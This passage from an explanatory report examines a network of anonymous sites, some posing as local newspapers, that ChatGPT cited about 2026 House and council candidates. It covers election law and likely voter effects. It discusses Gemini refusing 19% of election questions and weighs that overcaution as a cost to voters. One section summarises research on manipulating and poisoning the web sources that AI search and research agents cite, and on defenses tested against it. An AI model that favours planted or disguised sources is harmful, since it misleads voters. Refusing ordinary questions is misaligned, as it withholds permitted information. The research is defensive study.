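Evans also said that when someone raises an issue, "we take action to improve our model responses." It is unclear what OpenAI changed. The five repeats came after this reply and all cited the *Beacon*, so any fix had not changed the answer to that query by then. Bot Mutiny doesn't say how long NPR waited before the repeats, and a change might have taken effect later.

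OpenAI had updated its election policy two days before NPR's test began. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT gets registration rules, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, a nonprofit, and vote counts from the Associated Press. Neither source covers candidates' positions, so questions like NPR's still depend on an ordinary web search. OpenAI also prohibits using its products for mass campaign messaging or for deception about where AI-generated content comes from. If the network's operator wrote the articles with ChatGPT, that might break those rules, but nobody has shown which tool the operator used. The rules apply to people who use OpenAI's products and don't restrict which websites ChatGPT may cite.

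### Keeping such sites out of answers

The obvious first step is for OpenAI to block the 37 domains, which would not harm genuine local papers if the list is right. But OpenAI could do this only after someone had found the sites, and VisionHeight and NPR took weeks to find them and publish their findings. The operator could then move the articles to new domains for a few dollars per domain.

A filter could catch new sites without waiting for a reporter to find them, but it is hard to decide what the filter should look for. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested defenses against web pages rewritten to attract AI citations without changing their facts. Each test question came with ten pages, one of them rewritten, and an attack succeeded if the model used the rewritten page to support its answer.

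| Defense | Successful attacks, average of five models | Use of honest pages, compared with answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 88% |
| Removing pages with statistically unusual text | 50% | 88% |
| Warning the model about manipulated sources | 47% | 83% |
| GEO Defender | 6% | 94% |

GEO Defender, the researchers' own system, includes a small ranking model and a set of written lessons that help the answering model judge sources. The ranking model was trained on pairs of original and rewritten pages to place the rewritten one lower. The plain warning had more effect on GPT-5.5, where it cut successful attacks from 45% to 36%. But GPT-5.5's use of honest material also fell from 90% to 72%, apparently because the warning made the model more suspicious of everything.

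The 6% is impressive, but a filter like this might miss the *Beacon*, because it detects optimized writing and the problem with the *Beacon* is its hidden owner. An operator could get past the filter by writing plainly. The filter could also lower the ranking of a real local paper that had followed a consultant's advice on getting cited. The honest pages in the tests were ordinary web pages, so the results don't show what would happen to honest pages optimized in the same way.

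Excluding a whole class of sources is more reliable but also more damaging. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied AI systems that write long reports from many web searches. Dropping pages with user-written content, such as Reddit threads, kept planted text out of the reports but made them worse. Simple automated checks didn't reliably find the planted text. For local politics, the equivalent would be to exclude small news sites that nobody has vetted, some of which are the only outlets that send reporters to local city council meetings.

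Einarsson and colleagues tested a list of trusted sources in Iceland, both as advice to the model and as a strict limit. Adding the list to the model's instructions as advice had little effect, raising the share of citations that went to listed websites from 12% to 21%. The strict version limited the model to about 670 vetted articles. Reviewers judged that it answered the question in 48.5% of cases, compared with 91.5% with open web search. When it did answer, it was about as accurate as with web search. Part of the gap in coverage was due to the articles' age, since they were written between 2011 and 2013, and the model could probably answer more questions with a more current collection. Open web search had problems too, as reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers they examined.

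Democracy Works and the Associated Press are in effect trusted lists with one entry each, and they suit subjects that have an official answer. A list for candidates' positions would need campaign websites, voter guides and local papers, and someone would have to decide which papers qualify. Einarsson and colleagues point out that this concentrates editorial power in whoever keeps the list. The list would also favor established publications. If a reporter had started a real paper in Kalamazoo in September 2026, it would have been missing from the list, just as the *Beacon* would.

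Labels would keep the sites in the results but tell readers about them. There is much less evidence for labels, and Einarsson and colleagues list testing them on users as future work. Expert labeling is slow, and the team paid reviewers about €10 per answer. Too few answers had more than one reviewer to show whether reviewers agree about bad sources. Labels can also be unfair, as States Newsroom found when NewsGuard grouped it with sites that hide their donors.

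A simpler label could show only facts that a program can look up. Beside a link to the *Beacon*, ChatGPT might display "site registered 15 September 2026; no owner named". This wouldn't require anyone to rate the journalism, and a genuine new paper could remove the second part by naming its owner. Operators would adapt by buying older domains or naming a shell company, but a named company would at least give reporters something to investigate. Whether readers would pay attention is unknown.

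Gemini declined to answer 19% of NPR's questions. Declining is the surest way to avoid citing a fake newspaper, but it also means that voters get no links to real local papers and learn nothing about the candidates. Companies also have a reason to avoid refusals because, as Bernard notes, both OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals to discuss certain political topics against a model in their tests for political bias.

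A chatbot could instead answer as far as its sources allow and say what they don't cover. The Icelandic service usually told users when its vetted articles didn't cover a question, and 87% of the answers that reviewers marked as failing to address the question contained such a notice. For a Michigan council race, ChatGPT could say that it had found only one site covering a candidate and that the site doesn't name its owner. ChatGPT would still link to small genuine outlets, and voters would know how little evidence supports the answer.

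## Whether the sites were undisclosed political advertising

The ten sites that posed as local newspapers misled readers about what they were, whoever ran them, but they may still have been legal. Federal election law requires political committees' public websites to carry a disclaimer naming who paid for them. Most other people who publish for free on their own sites don't need one. Since the operator is unknown, nobody can yet tell which rules applied to the 37 sites.

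### The ethical charge

Four claims make up the argument that the sites were deceptive:

1. The sites promote candidates.
2. They present themselves as news outlets.
3. Readers would judge the articles differently if they knew who was behind them.
4. Hiding that information therefore misleads readers.

Few people would dispute that the sites promote candidates. Calling them "advertising" also suggests that somebody paid for them, and there is no evidence of a payment. A volunteer who builds websites for a favorite candidate is campaigning rather than buying ads. But a volunteer's websites can also mislead readers, so the argument that these sites are misleading doesn't depend on whether anyone paid for them.

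Ten of the 37 sites present themselves as news, and most of the others don't. The charge of deception therefore applies to only about a quarter of the network, though ChatGPT cited those ten sites most. Critics can still make the lesser complaint that the openly partisan sites don't name an owner.

The respectable case for anonymous political writing applies well to the opinion sites but poorly to the *Beacon*. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, after the state fined a woman who had handed out flyers against a school tax, some of them signed only "concerned parents and tax payers". People who read such a flyer know that someone wants their vote and hasn't given a name, and they can discount it accordingly. Readers of the *Beacon* have no such warning, because the site looks like the work of a local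 newsroom.

Another defense is that the articles may be accurate, which counts in the sites' favor, especially compared with operations that invent scandals. No one has reported a false claim about a candidate on the 37 sites, and a voter who read about McCann's policies in the *Beacon* may have learned something true. But the *Beacon* also describes itself as "Reporting on Kalamazoo, southwest Michigan", and 16 stories about one politician don't support that claim. Readers also expect a newspaper to have looked at the other candidate's plans. If the *Beacon* mentions none, they would assume the candidate has none, although nobody there may have looked.

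The claim that readers would judge the articles differently if they knew the sponsor has the weakest support. It is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these sites. The operator's choice of newspaper names is some evidence for it. Each of the ten candidates already had an opinion site, so the extra trouble suggests that the operator expected the disguise to help. The disguise may have been meant to help with ChatGPT's search more than with people, but people still see the newspaper name beside the chatbot's answer.

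How much disclosure would matter also depends on who built the sites. Learning that a retired teacher in Kalamazoo had built the *Beacon* would probably change a reader's opinion less than learning that a super PAC had.

Bot Mutiny quotes Renée DiResta suggesting a remedy that avoids this difficulty. An operator unwilling to disclose the funding could at least have said that the sites were "a linked effort", without naming anyone. Readers would have learned most of what they needed to know from a note on the *Beacon* that the same people ran nine similar sites for nine other Democrats.

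DiResta's distinction between tuning a message for chatbots and posing as a news outlet is sound, partly because candidates can get results openly, without a fake news outlet. *The 'Do My Own Research' Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, an article in the political consulting trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, gives the example of Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat whose official congressional website and YouTube channel had timely statements and clips organized by issue. AI systems found the official site before they found her campaign site or her opponents' sites, and Sherrill controlled about half of the citations in her Google AI profile. The article calls that share unusually high for any candidate, and a challenger or a city council candidate has no congressional website to build on.

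Disguised advertising has a long history, as Patrick Warren told NPR, but it can still deceive people. Newspapers long ago began to address this by printing the word "advertisement" above paid pages that looked like articles. That works because readers see the label and the text together, but a chatbot can repeat the text without the label.

NewsGuard's audit of chatbots' answers about the midterms suggests that chatbots usually don't tell readers when a site they cite is partisan. Of the 168 answers, 81 cited a partisan site that looked like local news, but only one identified a cited site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). NewsGuard published the results on 25 September, only ten days after the 37 sites went up, so the audit almost certainly concerned older sites. Two news researchers wrote in Politico that voters "are unknowingly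 being served partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries," as quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026).

NewsGuard sells labels for news sources, so it gains if people think chatbots need them. Even so, one in 81 is very low. This also limits what DiResta's remedy could achieve, because an honest notice on the *Beacon* would have helped people who clicked through to the site and probably few others.

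### What counts as advertising in federal law

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) writes and enforces the rules on money in federal campaigns. Its disclaimer rule is 11 CFR 110.11, which stands in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*. The rule applies to four kinds of message:

- a political committee's public communications, its mass emails and all of its websites that are open to the public;
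- anyone's public communications that expressly advocate electing or defeating a clearly identified candidate;
- anyone's public communications that ask for contributions;
- anyone's electioneering communications.

Political committees include candidates' campaign committees, party committees and PACs. Express advocacy means wording such as "vote for McCann", as opposed to praise for McCann's plans.

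Except for the part about committees' own websites and emails, the rule depends on the definitions of "public communication" and "electioneering communication", which leave out most of the internet. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public communication* covers broadcasts, newspaper and magazine items, billboards, mass mailings, phone banks and other political advertising to the general public. It includes internet content only if someone has "placed or promoted" it for a fee on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electioneering communication* limits the second term to broadcast, cable and satellite communications.

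Publishing an article on one's own website is therefore not a public communication, even if the article tells people how to vote, and a link from ChatGPT doesn't make it one. Promotion "for a fee" means paying the website or platform to increase a message's circulation, prominence or availability, so an operator who pays a consultant to make ChatGPT more likely to cite its pages hasn't paid OpenAI for promotion. Bot Mutiny notes in a summary of a separate investigation that ChatGPT also carries ads. A political committee that bought one would need a disclaimer. If a voter saw a paid link and an unpaid link to the same article in one conversation, the rule for public communications would cover only the paid one.

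The FEC chose this boundary deliberately. It originally left all internet communications out of the definition, but a federal court ruled in *Shays v. Federal Election Commission* that it could not exclude them all. The commission responded with *Internet Communications* (2006), which added only paid ads on other people's websites. It has amended the definition twice since then, and the definition still excludes free content.

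The commission reasoned in part, in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, that traditional media charge substantial advertising fees, whereas most people who want to communicate online can afford to. In 2006 a cheap website usually meant a small speaker, and few people wanted federal rules for bloggers. The low cost now also lets one operator run ten websites that present themselves as separate newspapers. The exemption is still reasonable because it protects a great many ordinary people, but a cheap website is now a much weaker sign of a small speaker.

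### Applying the rules to possible operators

The duty to disclose depends mainly on who was behind the sites. For those promoting House candidates, it works out roughly as follows.

| Operator | Disclaimer on its own free website | Report of its spending |
|---|---|---|
| Political committee, including a super PAC | required, whatever the site contains | required |
| Candidate's campaign | required, naming the campaign committee as payer | required |
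| Unpaid private person | not required | not required |
| Company or nonprofit that isn't a political committee | generally not required | required above $250 for express advocacy |

A political committee would have had the clearest duty to include a disclaimer. Its website needs one even if no page expressly asks for a vote, according to a Federal Election Commission guide for journalists. If no candidate authorized the site, the notice must state that and give the committee's full name and an address, telephone number or website. It must also be clear and conspicuous, so it can't be in small print that a reader could easily overlook. NPR couldn't identify the operator of the 37 sites, so they presumably have no such notice. If a super PAC owned them, that omission could violate the disclaimer rule.

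A campaign's notice is simpler, and the Federal Election Commission's *Advertising and disclaimers* gives the sample wording "Paid for by the Sam Jones for Congress Committee." McCann's campaign would have needed a similar notice on the *Beacon* if it had owned the site, but nothing shows that it did.

On 30 June 2026, shortly before the sites appeared, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. The ruling gave party committees more freedom to pay for things like websites, but it didn't remove the disclaimer rule for committees' websites.

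Unpaid supporters have the most freedom. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uncompensated Internet activity by individuals that is not an expenditure*, the value of a person's own unpaid work online does not count as an expenditure, even if that person coordinates with a candidate. A similar rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) keeps the same work from counting as a contribution. Both rules also exempt the equipment and services the person uses, including software and domain names. One unpaid supporter with an AI subscription could have built sites for all ten House candidates, and taken requests from their campaigns, without posting a notice or filing a report.

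According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the exemption also covers a corporation wholly owned by individuals, as long as it works mainly on the internet and doesn't get a substantial part of its revenue elsewhere. The exemption doesn't cover payments of more than a nominal fee for public communications. A freelancer paid to write the *Beacon*'s articles wouldn't qualify, because the work must be uncompensated.

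Companies and nonprofits outside these categories generally don't need a disclaimer on their own free websites, but they may have to report independent expenditures. These are spending on communications that expressly advocate for or against a candidate and aren't coordinated with a campaign. Anyone who spends more than $250 on them for a given election in a calendar year must report it to the FEC, unless an exemption applies. In roughly the last three weeks before an election, they must report spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. Spending on a free website can count, because the message doesn't have to be a public communication.

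The reporting rule probably applies more readily to the opinion sites than to the fake newspapers. Articles that urge people to vote for McCann are probably express advocacy. A *Beacon* story about McCann's affordability plan might not be, if it doesn't include an appeal to vote, so posing as a newspaper could reduce the operator's legal duties as well as mislead readers. Registering ten opinion sites at about $10 a domain costs around $100, which is under the threshold, but the cost of hiring a vendor to fill them would very likely exceed it. Reporters could look for a matching payment in FEC reports on the ten races, although a missing report wouldn't show whether the operator had broken the rule or was exempt.

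A company or nonprofit becomes a political committee, whether or not it registers as one, if it raises or spends more than $1,000 a year to influence federal elections and its major purpose is electing candidates. An organization set up only to run the 37 sites might meet that test, and its websites would then need disclaimers.

The legal question may also depend on who owns the domains. If a marketing firm owned the sites and a sponsor paid it to publish the articles, the articles would arguably be public communications, because the sponsor would have placed them for a fee on another person's website. A political committee would then need a disclaimer on every article it sponsored, and any other sponsor would need one on articles containing express advocacy. The registrar's customer records could therefore matter as much for the legal question as for identifying the operator.

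Courts have also limited how much spending a group can describe as unpaid internet activity. *Campaign Legal Center v. Federal Election Commission* (2022) concerned Correct the Record, a super PAC that openly coordinated with Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and relied on the internet exemption. The court ruled that the FEC had acted unlawfully when it dismissed a complaint about the group's spending. A professional operation that worked with the ten campaigns could not assume it was exempt from the contribution limits just because its articles appeared on free websites.

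### The press exemption

An operator might also argue that the *Beacon* is a newspaper. Federal law exempts the cost of news stories, commentary and editorials from the limits on contributions, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *News story, commentary, or editorial by the media* explicitly includes websites. The Code's *Exceptions to Expenditures* contains a parallel exemption for expenditures.

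The exemption is much narrower if a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. To qualify, a news story must then be a bona fide news account in a publication of general circulation. It must also belong to a general pattern of campaign coverage that gives "reasonably equal coverage to all opposing candidates" in the area. The *Beacon* clearly fails the second condition because it covered only McCann.

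For any other owner, the text doesn't require balance. A private company could publish one-sided articles about one candidate and still claim the exemption, as an opinion magazine might. The FEC and the courts also ask whether an outlet is a press organization and was acting as one. The *Beacon* would have difficulty showing this, with sixteen stories about a single candidate on a site less than seven weeks old. But ruling against it would require government officials to decide what counts as journalism, and the next outlet they judge could have real reporters and a strong slant. That is a good reason to prefer a disclosure rule based on who pays, which wouldn't require officials to judge the articles.

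Even if a political committee qualified for the press exemption, its website would still need a disclaimer, because the exemption only affects how the law counts money and the disclaimer rule covers all of a committee's public websites.

### State and local candidates

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope and Definitions* defines an election as one for federal office, so federal campaign rules don't govern articles that promote only city council candidates or judges. For the *Wolverine State Report*'s coverage of five Michigan city council candidates, any duty to name a sponsor would come from Michigan law.

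State disclaimer laws don't apply to a message that concerns only federal candidates, according to the Federal Election Commission. Michigan's law therefore doesn't apply to the *Beacon*, nor does Arizona's apply to a site that promotes only JoAnna Mendoza, who was running for the House. A site that mixed House and state candidates would lose that exemption. The network includes candidates at every level, so an investigator would have to check each site, and the answers could differ even between sites with the same operator and template.

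In September, before the NPR story, Covington lawyer Shapanka warned in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states. This left campaigns, vendors and AI developers with outdated rules "written for other problems." Shapanka was writing generally, not about the 37 sites. Much of the gap in the rules has little to do with AI, though, since a nonprofit could have put up an unsigned fake newspaper in 2006 under the same exemption for free websites.

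### Reactions and enforcement

Conservative writers took up the story at once. *NPR Reveals Democrat Scheme to Rig AIs Into Deceiving Voters* (Strom, 2026) appeared on the blog HotAir the day after NPR's report, with a description that refers to a "Democrat-backed AI misinformation campaign." That description goes well beyond the evidence, since nobody has shown that Democrats backed the sites, and "misinformation" normally means false claims, which no one has reported on the sites. The complaint that the sites deceive voters is fairer, at least about the ten lookalikes.

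Smith, writing for Legal Insurrection, was more careful. Smith complains that voters may be getting "political pitches dressed up as local reporting", and jokes that the *Beacon* has "a rather narrow definition of local news." This complaint is close to DiResta's objection and doesn't depend on who the sponsor is.

The closest thing to a reaction from the left was about another website. Werdmuller objected to the Ballot Brief, the AI-built election guide, and argued that people had paid too little attention to reference sites built to influence chatbots. The Ballot Brief's owner uses his own name, so DiResta's disclosure test wouldn't resolve Werdmuller's complaint, which is that one man can have so much influence over chatbots' answers about an election. The same objection would apply to the 37 sites even if each prominently named its owner. Bot Mutiny's account includes no comment from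 Mendoza or the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee on whether the sites were acceptable.

No formal complaint about the sites has become public, and no election lawyer appears to have published an analysis of them. The FEC keeps complaints confidential until it closes them, so one could exist, although whoever filed it would be free to announce it. The commission lacked a quorum in the summer of 2026, so it could receive complaints but couldn't open an investigation, which requires the votes of four commissioners.

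Better-known proposals for online disclosure wouldn't have covered the sites either. Senators have introduced versions of the Honest Ads Act since 2017. It would extend disclosure rules to more paid online political ads, but the 37 sites have no known ads. A law aimed at them would have to cover free websites, perhaps by requiring a notice from anyone who spends above a certain amount on sites that promote candidates. A threshold of a few thousand dollars would exempt most bloggers and apply to a sponsor who hired a firm, but not to an individual who used AI to build the same 37 sites for a few hundred dollars.

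## Whether the citations could have influenced voters

The citations may have changed a few votes, but probably only a handful in any House district. A citation changes a vote only if a voter asks a chatbot about the race, gets an answer that draws on the network, believes a claim from it, and then changes whom they vote for or whether they vote. Surveys give a fair idea of how many people ask. NPR's test, in which 19 of 37 answers cited the network, gives some idea of what those people saw. Nobody has measured whether anyone believed the articles or acted on them.

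### How many voters asked a chatbot

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the elections, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October. Of those users, 76% wanted candidates' positions on issues and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news site's summary of the survey. That is about 6% of all adults asking about positions and 3% asking for help with the choice.

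The percentages for each purpose are based on only 427 people, with a margin of error of 5.7 points. They also cover every race on the ballot, so the 6% includes anyone who asked only about a Senate nominee. The survey doesn't show how many people asked about their House race.

Other surveys give higher figures. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May poll of 1,892 registered voters for Caucus AI, the company that records what chatbots tell people about candidates. Fifteen percent said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. People tend to do less by October than they intended in May, which may explain much of the gap. Only 9% of voters who were undecided between the parties, and perhaps the easiest to sway, expected to use a chatbot this way.

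Caucus AI concluded that this group is large enough to decide close elections, but it has a commercial reason to think so. Fifteen percent of voters could decide almost any close race if they all moved the same way, but the argument leaves out how many of them changed their minds because of what a chatbot told them, which the poll didn't measure.

The question's wording also makes a large difference. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March survey of 1,000 adults, 44% used chatbots at least occasionally to inform themselves about politics. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* cites a finding that about one voter in seven used AI for election information in 2024 and adds that the share "keeps climbing." Pew's 8% doesn't show an increase, but Pew surveyed all adults rather than only voters, and did so before the election was over.

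AI summaries of search results probably exposed few additional voters to the network, because in NPR's test neither Google's summaries nor its first page of results linked to it. Many more people read these summaries than use chatbots. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) estimates that about 60% of Americans read them.

### What they saw, and whether they opened the link

NPR's citation rate probably overstates how often voters' own questions led to the network, because NPR chose races that the sites covered. When the States United Democracy Center put candidate questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI, the answers drew mostly on Wikipedia. Some people had also voted before ChatGPT's first known citation of the sites, which further reduces the number of voters the citations could have influenced.

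Few of the voters who did see a link probably opened it. No study seems to have measured how often people open ChatGPT's citations to political sites, but people rarely open the links in Google's AI summaries. Chapekis and Lieb (2025), also at Pew, studied the browsing of 900 adults and found that those who saw a summary clicked a link inside it on only 1% of visits.

The Shorenstein Center's *Where People Saw Voting Information for the 2026 Elections* (2026) tracked the desktop browsing of 2,462 adults in the nine weeks before the midterms. Three quarters of them visited an AI service, but only 5% saw terms there about how or where to vote. About 1% or less of those encounters led to a government voting page within five minutes, compared with nearly a quarter of searches for voting information. The study covered voting procedures and excluded phones, so it is only a rough guide to what people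 do with a link to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*.

The citations could have influenced voters even if few people clicked on them, because the chatbot's answer can include a website's claim. A voter who reads in the answer that Sean McCann has the "Most detailed published affordability plan" has seen the claim without visiting any website.

On the other hand, people who use chatbots for news don't believe everything they read there. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 57% of them come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. It is hard to say how much this protects them from the *Beacon*, whose articles may be accurate. A reader looking for false statements might not notice that an answer relies on a source that covers one candidate.

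### Experiments with chatbots that try to persuade

Chatbots can change people's political opinions when instructed to. *Nature* and *Science* each published a large set of experiments on this in December 2025.

The *Nature* paper, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), is closer to this case because it concerned candidates. Before the 2024 election, 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

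*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, tested how well 19 AI models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements before and after talking to a model, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average shift was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A month after a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained.

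Later work has extended these findings to more skilled human competitors and to behavior. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with selected, well-paid human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured actions as well as attitudes. Its 14,779 British participants talked with chatbots that urged them to take steps such as signing a real petition under their own names or donating money, and the conversations had sizable effects on those actions. This weakens the objection that participants in such experiments report changed opinions only to be agreeable. However, signing a petition minutes after a conversation is much easier than voting against one's usual party weeks later.

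None of these effect sizes applies directly to the 37 sites. The researchers told the chatbots to persuade, but nobody gave ChatGPT that instruction about McCann. It answered a question and linked to a slanted source, quite possibly among better ones. The conversations in the *Science* experiments lasted nine minutes and seven turns on average, so the model could respond to each person's objections. These conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message of about 200 words. A voter who asks one question about affordability gets something closer to the fixed message, but milder.

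The comparison group differs too. Participants in the experiments either heard a persuasive case or didn't. If ChatGPT's answer had omitted the *Beacon*, a voter would still have gotten an answer about the same candidates, perhaps based on McCann's own website and just as favorable to McCann. The network's effect is the difference between those two answers, which could be close to zero.

One reason to expect a larger effect is that the *Beacon* is disguised as local news. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults, about half doubted that either party's campaign messages were factual. A claim that reaches these people as local news avoids that suspicion. The disguise may make each sentence more persuasive, but it seems unlikely to make up for the lack of any attempt to persuade.

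A suitable experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could give randomly chosen voters real ChatGPT answers to the same question, half of them produced with the 37 domains excluded, and then ask about the candidates. Detecting a one-point difference in vote choice in an evenly split district would take roughly 39,000 people in each group. Testing whether voters come away believing that McCann has the more detailed plan would be much cheaper. If they don't, their votes are unlikely to change.

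### A worked example for one House district

The example below multiplies the steps together for an imaginary district to show how quickly the numbers shrink. Every low and high figure is an assumption, even where a survey or test suggested it.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis of the middle figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | assumed |
| Voters who ask a chatbot about candidates' positions | 5% | 6% | 15% | Pew's survey; assumes voters resemble all adults |
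| Of those, people who ask ChatGPT about this race | 10% | 33% | 67% | assumed |
| Of those, people whose answer cites the network | 36% | 51% | 67% | NPR's test; assumes voters ask similar questions |
| Of those, people who take in a claim they wouldn't otherwise have met | 5% | 25% | 75% | assumed |
| Of those, people who switch their vote because of it | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | assumed |
| **Votes switched** | **0** | **15** | **about 1,500** | |

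In the middle column, about 3,000 people see an answer that cites the network, about 760 of them learn something from it, and 15 vote differently. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so 15 switches change it by 30 votes, or 0.01 percentage points. Someone who votes only because of the answer changes the margin by one vote.

The high column uses the most favorable value at every step. Its 10% switching rate is about what the *Nature* experiments found in Canada and Poland, where the chatbots were trying to persuade people. Even then, the lead moves by only one point. That would be enough to decide a very close race, but the assumptions are unlikely to all be that high at once.

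The most uncertain step in estimating how many votes changed is the last one, whether a voter who has taken in the claim then votes differently. The high and low values for that step differ by a factor of 100, compared with 15 for taking in the claim and less than 2 for the citation rate. These ranges are guesses, but fairly large changes to them would not alter their order. An experiment on voters would therefore improve the estimate a lot, while repeating NPR's test with thousands of questions would hardly improve it, though it would be useful for other reasons.

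The citations could have more effect on city council races, since voters know less about the candidates and ChatGPT cited the network in every answer about the five Michigan races. Suppose 10,000 people vote for a council seat, and 60 of them ask ChatGPT about it. If every answer cites the network, half of those 60 people take in a claim, and a tenth of that half switch their vote, three votes change. All of these numbers are assumed. Three votes rarely decide a race, but they are a larger share of the total than 15 votes in a House district.

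### The results in Michigan and Arizona

Both House candidates named in connection with the sites unseated Republicans. McCann beat Bill Huizenga, an eight-term congressman, in Michigan's 4th district. With 97% of the vote counted, McCann led by 50.1% to 43.3%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrat Sean McCann ousts Bill Huizenga*. No Democrat had won the district in more than 90 years, according to *Sean McCann flips Michigan's 4th US House district blue*, Spidel's (2026) report for the Kalamazoo public radio station.

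JoAnna Mendoza beat Juan Ciscomani in Arizona's 6th district. She had 53% of the vote and led by about eight points when the race was called, according to *Democrat JoAnna Mendoza wins CD6, unseating incumbent Juan Ciscomani* (Singer, 2026). These counts are from the days after the election, and the certified totals may differ slightly.

A fake newspaper promoted the Democrat in a district that then elected its first Democrat in 90 years, but this does not show that the newspaper influenced the result. Republicans lost control of Congress that week, and Democrats won in many places that the network never mentioned. The Michigan seat was already a toss-up, and McCann was a sitting state senator and a strong fundraiser. The Arizona district has a long history of close races and changing hands, according to Associated Press' *Democrat JoAnna Mendoza wins election to U.S. House* (2026). Whoever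 built the sites chose competitive races, so several of the ten candidates would have won anyway in a good year for Democrats.

McCann's lead of 6.8 points would be about 20,000 votes in a district the size of the imaginary one. In the middle column, about 3,000 people saw an answer that cited the network. Even if that answer had made all of them switch from the opponent to McCann, the lead would have changed by only 6,000 votes.

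A loss wouldn't have shown that the sites had no effect either, since a candidate can gain a few votes and still lose. It would be better to compare the ten districts with similar ones that the network ignored, but the effect is probably too small to detect that way. If we assume that the swing to the Democrats varied across districts with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average for ten districts would have a standard error of about one point, roughly a hundred times the effect in the middle column.

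### Lost trust

The citations may cause some harm even without changing any votes. Voters who learn that ChatGPT cited a fake newspaper may trust its other answers less, including correct ones about where to vote. They may also become suspicious of real local outlets, especially new ones with unfamiliar names. Supporters of a losing candidate gain a reason to think the contest was unfair, whether or not the sites changed the outcome. ISD argues that chatbots can affect both what Americans know about the electoral process and how much they trust it.

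The *Beacon* also lacks what people say they look for in factual information. In the AP-NORC survey, 71% said it was very or extremely important that a source explain how it gathered its information, and 63% said the same about giving more than one viewpoint. Readers who discover that ChatGPT's answer came from a site like this have good reason to feel misled, even if the answer didn't change their vote.

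Voters didn't have much trust in AI tools to lose, and losing some of it may be healthy. In the Caucus AI poll, only 14% of voters thought AI tools gave more accurate information about candidates than the candidates themselves did, and 36% considered neither accurate. If ChatGPT relies on whoever has written about a race, voters should be wary of its answers on local candidates. NPR's reporting helps by teaching them to be wary.

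That works for trust in ChatGPT, but much less well for trust in local news. A reader can respond to the story by checking ChatGPT's sources more often. It is far harder to tell the *Beacon* from a genuine small paper, and a reader who can't may end up trusting both less, even though the genuine paper had no part in the deception.

The size of this harm is unknown, because nobody seems to have measured trust before and after the story. The nearest experiment, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them through a human or a chatbot. Participants knew that a campaign was behind the message, so the experiment can't show how people react when they find out later. The harm also depends on how many people heard about the sites. NPR's story competed with a lot of other election news, and most voters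 have probably never heard of the *Kalamazoo Beacon*.
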